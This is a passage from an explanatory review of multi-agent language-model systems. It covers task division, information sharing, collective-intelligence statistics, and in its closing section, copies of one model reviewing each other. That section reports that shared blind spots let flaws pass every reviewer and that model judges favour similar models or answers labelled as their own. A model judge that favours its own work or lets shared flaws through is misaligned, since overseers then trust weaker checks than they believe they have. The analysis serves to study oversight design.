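| Office tasks | Exact results of earlier steps | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
| Travel plans, strict constraints | The whole itinerary | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

Teams of the strongest model gained a little when a short note was enough and lost when it was not. The largest loss was on travel plans with strict constraints, such as a total budget, that no worker can check by looking at one part of the trip. Yu and colleagues judged how much detail a note required from the structure of each task and did not measure β. The experiments therefore support the direction of the effect more than the formula.

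The comparison also favours the teams, because following a fixed plan can make a single agent worse. On ALFWorld, a single agent that chose its own steps scored 36.6% with the weakest model, 50.7% with the middle one and 90.3% with the strongest. Teams scored 54.5%, 55.2% and 89.5% respectively, so dividing the task gained 17.9 points with the weakest model but didn't help the strongest.

### Dividing by role

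Designers often divide work by role, with one copy as planner, another as executor and a third as critic. Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026), in *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, tested this division with copies of one 7-billion-parameter model. They used a procedure that repeatedly rewrote the prompts and kept changes that helped, with the same total number of model calls whether it was improving a single executor or the whole team.

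On 134 ALFWorld tasks, the improved executor working alone succeeded 75.4% of the time, about 10 points above its original version. The team succeeded 76.9% of the time, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance, and used 32.2 calls per task, compared with 18.0 for the single agent. In a shopping test, the team scored 0.185 and the single agent 0.245, though this difference could also be chance.

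Almost all of the team's improvement over the original agent came from the executor's prompt. The procedure left the planner's and critic's custom prompts empty, so both ran with default instructions. The planner intervened 537 times and the critic 163 times, but Dylan and colleagues found that these interventions didn't change the executor's decisions. Each trial of the team used more calls, so the procedure could try fewer versions of it. When the researchers made up for this by allowing the team two to three times as many calls, it only matched the single agent. A larger model might make better use of the roles.

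### Evidence that nobody shares

When copies working on parts of a task see different evidence, they have useful information to share, but they may not share it. Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study this problem in people. Everyone in a group knows some facts that favour a wrong option, and each member also has private facts that point to the right one when pooled. Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) built 65 such tasks for AI agents in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*.

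In one scenario, four agents choose where to send people during an emergency. They all know that a bridge leads to West City, a tunnel leads to East Town, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. One agent knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel. North Hill is the right choice because people can still use its driveway, but no agent has enough information to work this out alone.

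Across 15 models, groups got 30.1% of the tasks right after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts got 80.7% right. Groups of Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, but a single copy with all the facts scored 98.1%. People have the same difficulty to a lesser degree. On three of the tasks, discussion raised human accuracy from 12.5% to 38.5%, about half the way to the 60.4% that people reached with all the facts. Groups of GPT-4.1 went from 0.8% to 23.3%, less than a third of the way to the 73.3% that GPT-4.1 reached with all the facts.

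These tasks are harder than most divided work because the shared facts point to a wrong answer and nobody tells the agents that their information differs. GPT-4.1 generated most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept those on which copies of GPT-4.1 usually failed when they had partial information and succeeded when they had all of it.

To find out why groups failed, researchers forced each agent to reveal all its facts at the start. On 18 of the tasks, this raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups from 3.7% to 92.6%, and of Gemini 2.5 Flash groups from 17.3% to 98.2%. The agents could combine the evidence once they had it, so the groups had failed because agents didn't share it. Merely asking agents to share everything was less effective, raising the accuracy of GPT-4.1 groups only to 46.7% in a separate test on three tasks.

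A short procedure recovered most of the loss without telling the agents that they knew different things. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. Each then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining doubts before voting. GPT-4.1 groups reached 80.0% and Gemini 2.5 Flash groups 72.7%. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) argues that fixed procedures are too rigid for the variety of situations agents will face. But a designer who divides the evidence knows which copy has seen what, and can require each copy to report its evidence along with its conclusion.

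Adding agents may make it harder for them to share evidence. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 points in groups of three, but by less than one point in groups of seven. The gain did not shrink steadily as groups grew, and groups of different sizes had different tasks, so the effect of size alone is uncertain. If all the evidence fits in one context, giving it to one copy avoids the need to share it.

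### Continuing one effort or starting another

Even when a task divides well, the same number of model calls could instead be used for several fresh attempts at the whole task. *WybeCoder* (Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on writing programs with proofs of correctness. Its sequential agent wrote a program and proof, read the error messages from Lean and tried again. Its divided system split the proof into separate goals and gave each to a different copy. If a copy judged its goal impossible, another agent changed the program, and the system kept the finished proofs that still applied.

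With GPT-5, after only 22 calls, starting a second sequential agent was better than continuing the first. With the divided system, continuing the first run was better until about 1,200 calls. The divided system could build on partial results, while a sequential agent soon stopped benefiting from further attempts to repair its work.

But this does not make the divided system better overall. These are the shares of problems solved on Verina, a set of programming tasks:

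| Model | Sixteen sequential agents, up to 512 calls | Divided system, up to 1,024 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

Sixteen separate attempts did better than division for three of the four models, despite the lower limit on calls. Division looked more useful on very long problems. The divided system, using Claude 4.5 Opus, verified the sorting method Heapsort with 357 subagents. People had first split that problem into three parts and specified what each part had to do. Lean also checked every piece, a safeguard that written summaries lack.

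### Large research and software systems

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (June 2025) describes division on a larger scale, in which a lead agent plans a search, typically starts three to five subagents, and combines their findings. The lead was Claude Opus 4 and the subagents were copies of the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test, this system scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4. One of the test tasks, listing the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500, is easy to divide by company.

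The single-agent comparison did not give both systems the same token budget. Anthropic reports that its single agents use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and its multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a multi-agent system uses nearly four times as many tokens as one agent. In its analysis of a web research benchmark, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Running subagents and their searches in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, which a larger token budget for one agent would not do.

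Anthropic tested early versions on about 20 questions. A model graded the answers, and people looked for problems it missed. Vague briefings led to duplicated work. When several subagents studied a computer chip shortage, one researched the 2021 car industry crisis while two others investigated the same current supply chains. Anthropic then gave each subagent a clear objective, boundaries and a format for its answer. Subagents could also save long results to files, so the lead agent did not have to pass on every detail.

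Software is harder to divide because its parts depend on each other. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork*, the best coding agents lose nearly half their capability when two of them share a job. The largest software projects reduce this problem by having workers communicate mainly through the code and its tests.

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic used 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler, a program that translates the C language into instructions for a processor. He reports in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026) that the work took about 2,000 sessions over two weeks and cost just under $20,000. The resulting compiler had 100,000 lines of code and could compile the core of the Linux operating system, though it relied on an existing compiler, GCC, for one part of the startup code.

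No copy was in charge. Each chose a task, claimed it by writing a small file in a shared folder, and merged its changes into the shared code when it finished. Merge conflicts were frequent, but the copies usually resolved them. Automatic tests verified the work, and the compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini used.

The copies worked well in parallel while there were many separate failing tests. Compiling Linux was a single large test, so all 16 copies hit the same fault, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. The copies then found faults in different files and could work in parallel again. Changing the test reduced the share of the work that had to be done in sequence, which adding more copies could not have done.

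Cursor, which makes a coding tool, ran hundreds of agents on single projects. Wilson Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes a web browser project that produced over a million lines of code in about a week. Cursor reports using trillions of tokens in these experiments but gives no price. At first, all agents had equal status and locked a shared file while they claimed tasks. Twenty agents got only as much done as two or three would have, because most were waiting. Amdahl's law predicts that speed-up if 30–47% of the work is sequential.

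Cursor then split the agents into planners, which divided the project into tasks, and workers, which each completed a task without talking to other workers. A judge decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Cursor also tried an agent that checked and merged the workers' output, but removed it because it became a bottleneck. The browser could display simple websites, but outside developers who tried to compile the published code were at first unable to, so the number of lines of code is a poor measure of success.

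Neither software project included a single-instance comparison. If all 16 of Carlini's copies were busy for the full two weeks, one copy would have needed up to 32 weeks to do the same work, so the group probably saved a lot of time. One copy might have had less work to do in total, since it would have had no merge conflicts or duplicated repairs.

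## Whether groups have a general intelligence of their own

Carlini's and Cursor's groups both worked better after people reorganised them. If a good way of organising copies helps with every kind of task, designers can reuse it. Otherwise, they need to find one for each kind. Psychologists have similarly argued over whether a group of people that does well at one task tends to do well at others and, if so, whether the reason is its members or how they work together. They call the proposed general ability of a group the c factor, for collective intelligence. It is modelled on g, the general intelligence factor that Charles Spearman proposed in 1904 after noticing that pupils who did well in one school subject usually did well in others.

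### Factor analysis

Suppose five groups each do three tasks and receive these invented scores:

| Group | Puzzles | Brainstorming | Typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 6 |
| D | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Group A is good at all three tasks and group E is bad at all three, while the others each have a strength and a weakness. The correlation between any two tasks is 0.25. Factor analysis finds the weighted combination of tasks that captures the most variation between groups, which is called the first factor. Here the three tasks get equal weight, so A scores highest on the factor, E scores lowest, and B, C and D tie in the middle.

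If there are k tasks and every pair has correlation r, the first factor's share of the total variance is

(1 + (k − 1)r) / k

In the example, this is 1.5/3, or 50%. Even if the tasks were unrelated, the share would be 1/k for k tasks, or 33% for three and 20% for five. The share therefore means little without the number of tasks.

### The 2010 experiments

Woolley, Chabris and colleagues introduced the c factor in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), based on tests of 699 people in 192 groups. In their first study, 40 groups of three solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made a moral judgement, planned a shopping trip and typed a text together. Each group then played checkers against a computer. The second study had 152 groups of two to five people and ended with an architectural design task.

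The first factor explained 43% of the variance in the first study and 44% in the second, more than twice as much as the next factor. In tests of individual intelligence, the first factor typically explains 30–50%. The average correlation between tasks in the first study was 0.28, which by the formula above gives about 42% for five tasks. That correlation is modest, since one task's score accounts for only about 8% of the variance in another's. A group's c score, which combines the five tasks, was a much better predictor and had a correlation of 0.52 with the group's result at checkers.

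Members' own intelligence seemed to matter little. Across both studies, c correlated at 0.15 with the average intelligence of a group's members and at 0.19 with that of its most intelligent member. It correlated more strongly with social sensitivity (0.26), which Woolley and colleagues measured by asking people to identify feelings from photographs of eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking had lower c scores (−0.41), although only some groups wore the badges that recorded this. Groups with more women scored higher (0.23), largely because women did better on the eyes test. Cohesion, motivation and satisfaction did not predict c.

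Forming groups at random partly explains the weak link between c and members' intelligence. The average intelligence of three randomly chosen people varies only 58% as much as that of individuals, so differences in ability had less effect on the groups' scores. The first study was also small, so its correlation of 0.19 between average intelligence and c is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.13 to 0.47.

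### Replications with different tasks

In *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?*, Engel, Woolley and colleagues (2014) tested 68 groups of four, some talking in person and others using only text chat. A strong first factor appeared in both conditions. The eyes test predicted it about equally well in both (0.53 and 0.55), even though the people using chat couldn't see one another. This suggests that the test measures something broader than the ability to read faces.

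Jordan Barlow and Alan Dennis also studied groups that communicated by text but found no general factor (*‘Collective intelligence’ is not necessarily present in virtual groups*, LSE Business Review, 2017). Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta did find a general factor in three studies of 312 people, but they attribute it to members' individual intelligence (*Smart groups of smart people*, 2017). Rowe, Hattie and Munro tested 85 students in 29 groups and concluded that two factors described the results better than one (*High-performing teams*, 2024).

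These studies used different numbers of tasks, so their first factors are hard to compare directly. Turning the formula around gives the average correlation that each share implies. The task counts and most of the shares come from Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021), in *g versus c*, a review of the whole literature:

| Study | Groups | Tasks | First factor's share | Share if tasks were unrelated | Implied average correlation |
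|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woolley and colleagues, first study | 40 | 5 | 43% | 20% | 0.29 |
| Engel and colleagues, face to face | 32 | 8 | 49% | 13% | 0.42 |
| Engel and colleagues, text chat | 36 | 8 | 41% | 13% | 0.33 |
| Barlow and Dennis, text chat | 86 | 3 | 42% | 33% | 0.13 |
| Bates and Gupta, second study | 40 | 5 | 50% | 20% | 0.38 |
| Rowe, Hattie and Munro | 29 | 5 | 41% | 20% | 0.26 |

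The last column is exact only if all pairs of tasks are equally correlated, and otherwise slightly too high. It shows that Barlow and Dennis's 42% is a much weaker result than the 43% in the original study. Barlow and Dennis's groups used text chat to brainstorm, choose college applicants and plan a shopping trip. Engel and colleagues found a factor in groups that also used text chat, so the choice of tasks is a more likely explanation for the weaker result than the lack of speech.

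Graf-Drasch and colleagues compared earlier studies and found a single factor across tasks with a clear method and one right answer, such as logic puzzles, according to a summary in *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (Blanchard, Aidman and colleagues, 2025). Open-ended tasks, such as planning or settling a conflict, need several factors. A general factor that covers only puzzles would be of little use for predicting how a group would manage a research project.

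### Disagreements over the statistics

Rowe, Hattie and Munro found almost the same average correlation as Woolley and colleagues, so the two teams disagree mainly about how to describe the data. Rowe, Hattie and Munro use two factors, one for vocabulary and one for puzzles, brainstorming and memory. Neither the one-factor nor the two-factor model fits well by the usual standards, and the two-factor model's advantage is borderline because 29 groups are too few to distinguish the models reliably.

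Crede and Howardson (2017), in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, reanalysed six earlier samples and argued that the general factor for groups, c, explains little of the variation on many tasks. In Rowe, Hattie and Hester's review, c explained an average of 30% of the variance in a task's scores across eight samples. This is lower than the usual figure of 43% because it excludes variance that belongs to single tasks or to measurement error. But the same calculation for a standard test of individual intelligence also gave 30%, so the low percentage alone is not a reason to reject c while accepting g, the general factor for individuals.

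Crede and Howardson also suspected that the correlations were inflated. A group that doesn't try will score badly on every task, which produces a general factor without any general ability. Able members also raise their group's scores on every task. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018), in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, replied that the data do not show that the correlations were inflated, though they agreed that the measures need improvement. The dispute is partly about definitions. A group's low effort can count as part of c if the aim is to predict its next result, but not if the aim is to measure what it is capable of.

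*Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups* (Riedl, Kim and colleagues, 2021) is the largest analysis in favour of c. It pools 22 studies of 5,279 people in 1,356 groups, finds strong support for a general factor, and ranks how a group collaborates as the best predictor, ahead of individual skill and the group's make-up. Rowe, Hattie and Munro object that all 22 studies come from the same research network and use its own set of tests. This matters because, in the 2021 review, every attempt by Woolley and her collaborators reproduced the factor, while every independent attempt failed at least partly. Some of the attempts counted as failures, such as Bates and Gupta's, did find a general factor but explained it differently.

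Members of the original network have since revised the structure. In *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) analysed the same 1,356 groups and favoured three narrower factors, for memory, attention and reasoning, arranged in a hierarchy.

### How much comes from members' own ability

Woolley and colleagues found a correlation of 0.15 between c and the average intelligence of a group's members. At that correlation, individual ability would explain about 2% of the differences in c. Bates and Gupta put the share at around 80%. Blanchard and colleagues tested 105 pairs of students and found a correlation of 0.65, which corresponds to 42%.

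Much of this gap probably comes from the tests. Bates and Gupta's groups did tasks taken from intelligence tests, such as filling in missing letters, while typing and moral judgement are not usual measures of intelligence. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's study, members' average intelligence correlated at 0.69 with the group's score on visual puzzles, which were also part of the individual test, but at only 0.24 with the group's total score. Blanchard and colleagues used halves of the same puzzle test to measure individuals and pairs. They also dropped a geography quiz that barely correlated with their other tasks. The quiz was unreliable, but removing tasks that don't fit makes a single factor easier to find.

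Attempts to replicate the social predictors have had mixed results. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found no significant link between group scores and social sensitivity, turn-taking or the share of women, though with 29 groups they could have missed a moderate one. Blanchard and colleagues used a different test of social sensitivity and found that it still predicted c after they controlled for intelligence, but equal turn-taking did not. Pairs that did much better together than alone shared the talking less equally than the weakest pairs, perhaps because the better-informed partner took the lead.

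A useful c factor should also predict results on new tasks. In the review by Rowe, Hattie and Hester, its average correlation with later tasks was 0.26, with a margin of error from 0.10 to 0.40. The correlation for members' average intelligence was only 0.06 in the five samples that measured it, but three earlier and larger reviews of group performance found a correlation of 0.28. On this evidence, a group's c score predicts its later work about as well as its members' intelligence does. In Rowe, Hattie and Munro's study, the c score did not predict results on the Moon survival exercise, a type of exercise that Pappu and colleagues also gave to AI teams.

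### What the two accounts predict for copies

Groups made from one model have no differences in their members' trained ability. Any general factor among them must come from the number of copies, their prompts and tools, or the way they are organised. The two accounts of c then make different predictions. Suppose that human groups have an average correlation of 0.28 between tasks and that a share λ of the general factor comes from members' ability. Removing that part leaves an average correlation of

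0.28(1 − λ) / (1 − 0.28λ)

If λ is 80%, the correlation falls to 0.07 and the first factor explains 26% of the variance in five tasks, which is less than the 28% that chance alone can produce in samples like those of Woolley and colleagues. If λ is 2%, the correlation stays at 0.28 and the first factor explains 42%. A change in organisation should do little across tasks in the first case, but a good change should help on many tasks in the second.

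This calculation assumes that organisation varies as much among groups of copies as among groups of people. In the human studies, strangers with the same instructions probably organised themselves in fairly similar ways. Even if ability explained 80% of the differences between those groups, a designer could change results a lot by organising copies in ways that people never tried. The size of any c factor among copies will also depend on which arrangements the experimenter includes. Including a few groups in which messages never arrive would produce a general factor, because those groups would do badly at every task that requires cooperation.

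Human groups also differ from groups of copies because their members bring the same personalities and habits to every task. Two groups of copies with the same model, size, prompts and organisation differ only in their random draws, which are independent from one task to the next. Unless the copies keep a memory between tasks, one group cannot be consistently better than the other. A c factor for copies would therefore be a property of the setup, and any group with the same setup would share it.

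Groups that mix different models cannot cleanly test whether groups have a general intelligence of their own, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) compared 156 models on ten benchmarks and found that one factor explained 75% of the variance. An earlier analysis by Ilić and Gignac, described in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), found an average correlation of 0.73 between tests, which implies that one factor would explain a similar share of the variance across ten tests. If some groups contained strong models and others weak ones, a large general factor would appear even if how the groups were organised made no difference.

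### Coordination between copies in a guessing game

Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, used a guessing game to test whether prompts alone can change how copies work together. Each agent names a whole number, and the numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low. They cannot see one another's guesses and do not know how many agents there are.

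The game is hard for agents that respond alike. Ten copies that always make the same guess can only reach multiples of ten, so if the target is 297, they will alternate between 290 and 300 forever. They succeed if, for example, three guess 29 and seven guess 30. Random sampling helps by making their guesses differ. In 7,150 trial games with GPT-4.1, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 increased the odds of success by about half. Each extra member lowered the odds by about 8%, so a group of fifteen had 37% of the odds of a group of three.

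Riedl measures coordination by synergy, which is information that several agents' guesses provide together but not separately. For example, if a lamp lights up only when two coins match, one coin by itself says nothing about the lamp, but the two together determine it. One of the measures is

S = I(V_now; V_next) − Σ I(X_k; V_next), summed over all agents k

V is the group's error, X_k is agent k's current guess, and I is how much information one quantity gives about another. If S is positive, the group's current error gives more information about its next error than the sum of the information from each agent's guess alone. When copies guess alike, that sum counts the same information repeatedly, so S can be negative even if there is some synergy. Riedl therefore also checks pairs of agents, and whether any three predict the next error better than the best two of them.

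These measures can pick up patterns unrelated to teamwork, such as every agent reacting to the same feedback. To rule this out, Riedl recalculated them on shuffled data, either mixing up which agent made which guess or shifting the agents' guesses in time relative to one another.

In the main experiment, groups of ten GPT-4.1 copies played under three conditions. With plain instructions, the groups showed synergy over time but little coordination towards the target. Giving each copy a persona created stable differences between the copies. When the prompt also included an instruction to think about what other agents might do, these differences became complementary and served the shared goal. The copies had identical weights, so the prompts must have caused the change. This resembles the human finding on social sensitivity, although in human groups that sensitivity was a trait of the members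 rather than the result of an instruction.

The model still mattered, since only about one in ten teams of the small Llama-3.1-8B solved the game, according to The Decoder's *A new information theory framework reveals when multi-agent AI systems truly work*. Riedl also did not try to show that a team beats a single agent. One game can show that prompts change coordination, but for the process account of c to hold, the same prompts must also help on other tasks.

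### Groups of agents on several kinds of task

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied MoltBook, a social network with more than two million AI agents. They planted posts containing hard exam questions, problems whose clues were spread over several contributions, and simple exercises such as counting in turn. The agents' joint answers to the exam questions were far worse than those of leading models working alone. The agents rarely combined the clues and often failed even to count.

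Most posts got no reply. When agents did respond to the scattered clues, they often combined them correctly. Low participation therefore hurt the network on all three kinds of task, much as Crede and Howardson suspected that low effort hurt some human groups. If researchers compared many such networks with different reply rates, they would probably find a general factor that mostly measured how often agents reply.

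The test cannot detect a c factor because it covers only one society, and finding a correlation between tasks requires comparing many groups. Li and colleagues also define collective intelligence differently, as a group doing better than its best member. A set of groups could have a strong c factor even if none of them beat its best member, as long as the same groups did relatively well on every task.

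*Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) comes closer to the human experiments. It describes simulated social networks of 100 agents, with a different mix of personalities in each network. The agents in each network estimate quantities such as national statistics, and choose between two candidates in a hidden-profile task. But two kinds of task give only one correlation, which isn't enough to distinguish a general ability from a link between those two kinds of task.

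Fortuna and Bertalanič also used two kinds of task, but their copies never communicated, so the organisation did not vary. Kim and colleagues varied organisation the most, and their results are evidence against a strong general factor, because the same group structures that helped with financial analysis worsened performance in Minecraft. Conformity in debate is a better candidate for a general effect of organisation, since it appeared on every question set that Bertalanič and Fortuna tested.

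### An experiment to find a c factor for copies

None of these studies estimates a c factor for groups of copies. Researchers began looking for one in groups of language-model agents in 2026, but isolating the effect of organisation requires holding the model fixed. An experiment could test one model in several dozen arrangements that differ in the number of copies, their prompts, what each copy reads and how the group reaches its answer. *Self-Organizing Agent Teams Learn to Reason Together* (2026) gives a systematic way to describe such arrangements. It keeps the members fixed and lists who takes part in each step, for how many rounds, with what information and under what instructions.

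Every arrangement would have the same budget and do the same ten or more tasks, including estimation, programming, brainstorming, planning and problems with scattered evidence. One arrangement should be a single instance with the full budget. The experimenters would also have to separate poor cooperation from simple faults, such as answers in the wrong format, because these faults would lower scores on every task and look like a lack of general ability.

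Copies have an advantage over people as subjects because an experimenter can erase their memory and repeat a task. Let A be the variance in how good the arrangements are overall, B the variance in how well they suit particular tasks, and E the variance due to chance in one run. If every arrangement does each task R times, the average correlation between tasks is

A / (A + B + E/R)

If A is 1, B is 2 and E is 10, one run per task gives a correlation of only 0.08, and the experimenters might conclude that no c factor exists. With twenty runs per task, the correlation is 0.29, about the same as in human groups. Repeated runs also show whether a low correlation comes from chance or from arrangements that suit only some tasks. Human experiments can rarely separate these two causes, because people remember a task they have already done.

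If A is much larger than B, a designer could choose one good arrangement and use it widely. If B is larger, as Kim and colleagues' results suggest, the designer would have to choose an arrangement for each kind of task. The experimenters should then check whether scores on nine tasks predict the ranking on a tenth. They should also repeat the experiment with a second model, because an arrangement that compensates for one model's weaknesses may be useless to another.

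## Copies as reviewers of other copies

Many systems use some copies of a model to check other copies' work. A reviewing copy may look for bugs in a program, grade an answer or approve a change. Designers often add reviewers to make the check stricter, but this works only if the reviewers miss different flaws.

Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of flaws. If three reviewers err independently, a flaw gets past all of them with probability 0.1³, or 0.1%. Now suppose that 8% of flaws are invisible to every copy of a model, perhaps because training gave it a false belief about a piece of software. A copy that misses 10% of all flaws must then miss about 2.2% of the visible ones, and the share of flaws that gets past N copies is

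0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022^N

In this example, two copies together miss 8.04% of flaws, and three miss 8.001%. Adding copies after the second therefore catches almost no further flaws, and three copies let through 80 times as many flaws as three independent reviewers. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal this difference, because each copy and each independent reviewer misses 10% of flaws. The operator has to compare which flaws each reviewer missed.

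With the same numbers, agreement between copies proves little. If one program in five has a flaw and reviewers never reject a sound program, the chance of a flaw after one approval is 2.4%. Two more approvals from copies lower it only to 2.0%, while two more from independent reviewers would lower it to 0.025%.

### When unanimity points to a common fault

Extra approvals can even make a flaw more likely. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, show this with a police line-up, where witnesses try to pick out a criminal. In a fair line-up, a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one 13.3% of the time. But suppose 1% of line-ups are biased, for example because only the suspect fits the description, and then a witness picks the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt after n witnesses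 have all picked the suspect is

[0.99 × 0.52^n + 0.01 × 0.9^n] / [0.99 × (0.52^n + 0.133^n) + 0.02 × 0.9^n]

The probability of guilt rises to 94% when three witnesses pick the same suspect, then falls to 59% with ten and almost 50% with 23. A fair line-up rarely produces ten identical picks, because each witness fails to recognise a guilty suspect about half the time. A long unanimous run is therefore a sign of bias. Gunn and colleagues point to a rule in ancient Jewish law that acquitted a defendant if all the judges voted to convict.

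Unanimity among copies suggests a common fault only if the copies often disagree about sound work. If each copy approves 99.9% of sound programs, unanimous approval is normal.

### Judges that favour similar models

A judge that shares a model's false beliefs will accept its wrong answers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether this happens with a measure of similarity called CAPA:

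CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Observed agreement is the probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all questions. Chance agreement is how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree if they spread their errors evenly over the wrong options. If two models are each right on 60% of four-option questions, their chance agreement is 0.6² + 0.4²/3, or about 41%. If they actually agree on 65% of the questions, CAPA is 0.40. Unlike the error correlation ρ, CAPA counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

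Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers to exam questions without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. Much of this correlation arises because more accurate models also resemble the judges more, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after controlling for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as 71% correct and Llama-3.1-70B as 67% correct, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

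The experiment does not prove that similarity causes lenient judging. Multiple-choice accuracy imperfectly measures the quality of written answers, so some of the remaining correlation may reflect quality.

Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with the others in its group that came from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes, which agrees with the study of 350 models described earlier.

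### Models that favour their own work

Judges may also favour their own answers, but a strong model can rate its answers highly simply because they are good. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore measures self-preference as how much more often a judge chooses its own inferior answer than it chooses a similarly inferior answer from a comparable model.

Some of this bias comes from knowing who wrote what. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found that self-preference disappeared when judges did not know the source. Judges scored work higher when told it was their own and lower when told it was another's, regardless of who had produced it. Hiding authorship is therefore a simple precaution, but it may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favoured models from their own family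 even after researchers adjusted for quality.

While still producing an answer, models also often leave errors in it that they would correct if a user had made them. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) gives an average rate of 64.5% for this failure across 14 open models, and *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. Adding the word "Wait" to the output reduced the open models' rate by 89.3%, so they could usually recognise the error. A fresh copy that receives the work as someone else's text should avoid this problem, but it still has no knowledge that the first copy lacked.

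### Panels of judges

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much a panel of different models adds. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine judges were worth 2.2 independent votes.

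All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been right about 99.98% of the time. The panel scored 72.0% and its best member scored 71.8%. On three other question sets, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, although finding the best member requires questions with known answers. Rewording the prompt or raising the temperature hardly changed the correlation, and having the judges reason step by step raised it to 0.46.

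Some of these shared errors may come from differences in definition. In about half of the cases where every judge was wrong, the judges wrongly answered "contradiction", so the models may use that word more broadly than people do. This cannot explain the whole result, because the panel was worth only 2.0 effective votes on a test that asked the judges to choose the better of two replies.

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) found that panels of small models were not clearly more accurate judges than the best single model. Each model marked almost 65,000 answers as right or wrong after being given the correct answer. The best model was right 89.55% of the time. Of the ten possible panels of three drawn from the top five models, the best scored 89.61% and the worst 88.82%. The best panel's gain of 0.06 percentage points over the best model is too small to distinguish from chance,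 and the panel needed three times as many calls.

Debate among copies made the judging worse. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04% after a debate, compared with 87.81% for one copy alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that judges have little to discuss when the verdict is either right or wrong.

### How many approvals to require

A committee that approves or rejects work need not use a majority vote. If wrong approvals are very costly, it can require four approvals out of five, or all five. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, combine the costs and the share of bad work into one number:

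κ = (share of bad work × cost of a wrong approval) / (share of good work × cost of a wrong rejection)

Requiring one more approval, k + 1 instead of k, reduces the expected cost if

P(exactly k approvals | good) < κ × P(exactly k approvals | bad)

This is because the stricter rule changes the decision only for work that gets exactly k approvals.

Suppose five reviewers examine 1,000 software changes, of which 200 are bad. A wrong approval costs 20 times as much as a wrong rejection, so κ is 5. Each reviewer approves 80% of good changes and 20% of bad ones. In one case, all errors are independent. In the other, errors on good changes are independent, but one bad change in ten has a flaw that no reviewer can see. Reviewers then approve 11% of the other bad changes, so their average stays at 20%. With the cost of a wrong rejection as the unit, the results are:

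| Approvals required | Good changes rejected | Bad changes approved, independent errors | Total cost | Bad changes approved, shared blind spot | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 46 | 11.6 | 278 | 22.1 | 488 |
| 4 of 5 | 210 | 1.3 | 237 | 20.1 | 613 |
| 5 of 5 | 538 | 0.1 | 539 | 20.0 | 938 |

A designer who assumes that reviewers err independently will require four approvals and expect a cost of 237. With the blind spot, the cost is 613, which is higher than if three approvals were required. Requiring four rejects 164 more good changes than requiring three but stops only two more bad ones, because it cannot stop the 20 that every reviewer approves.

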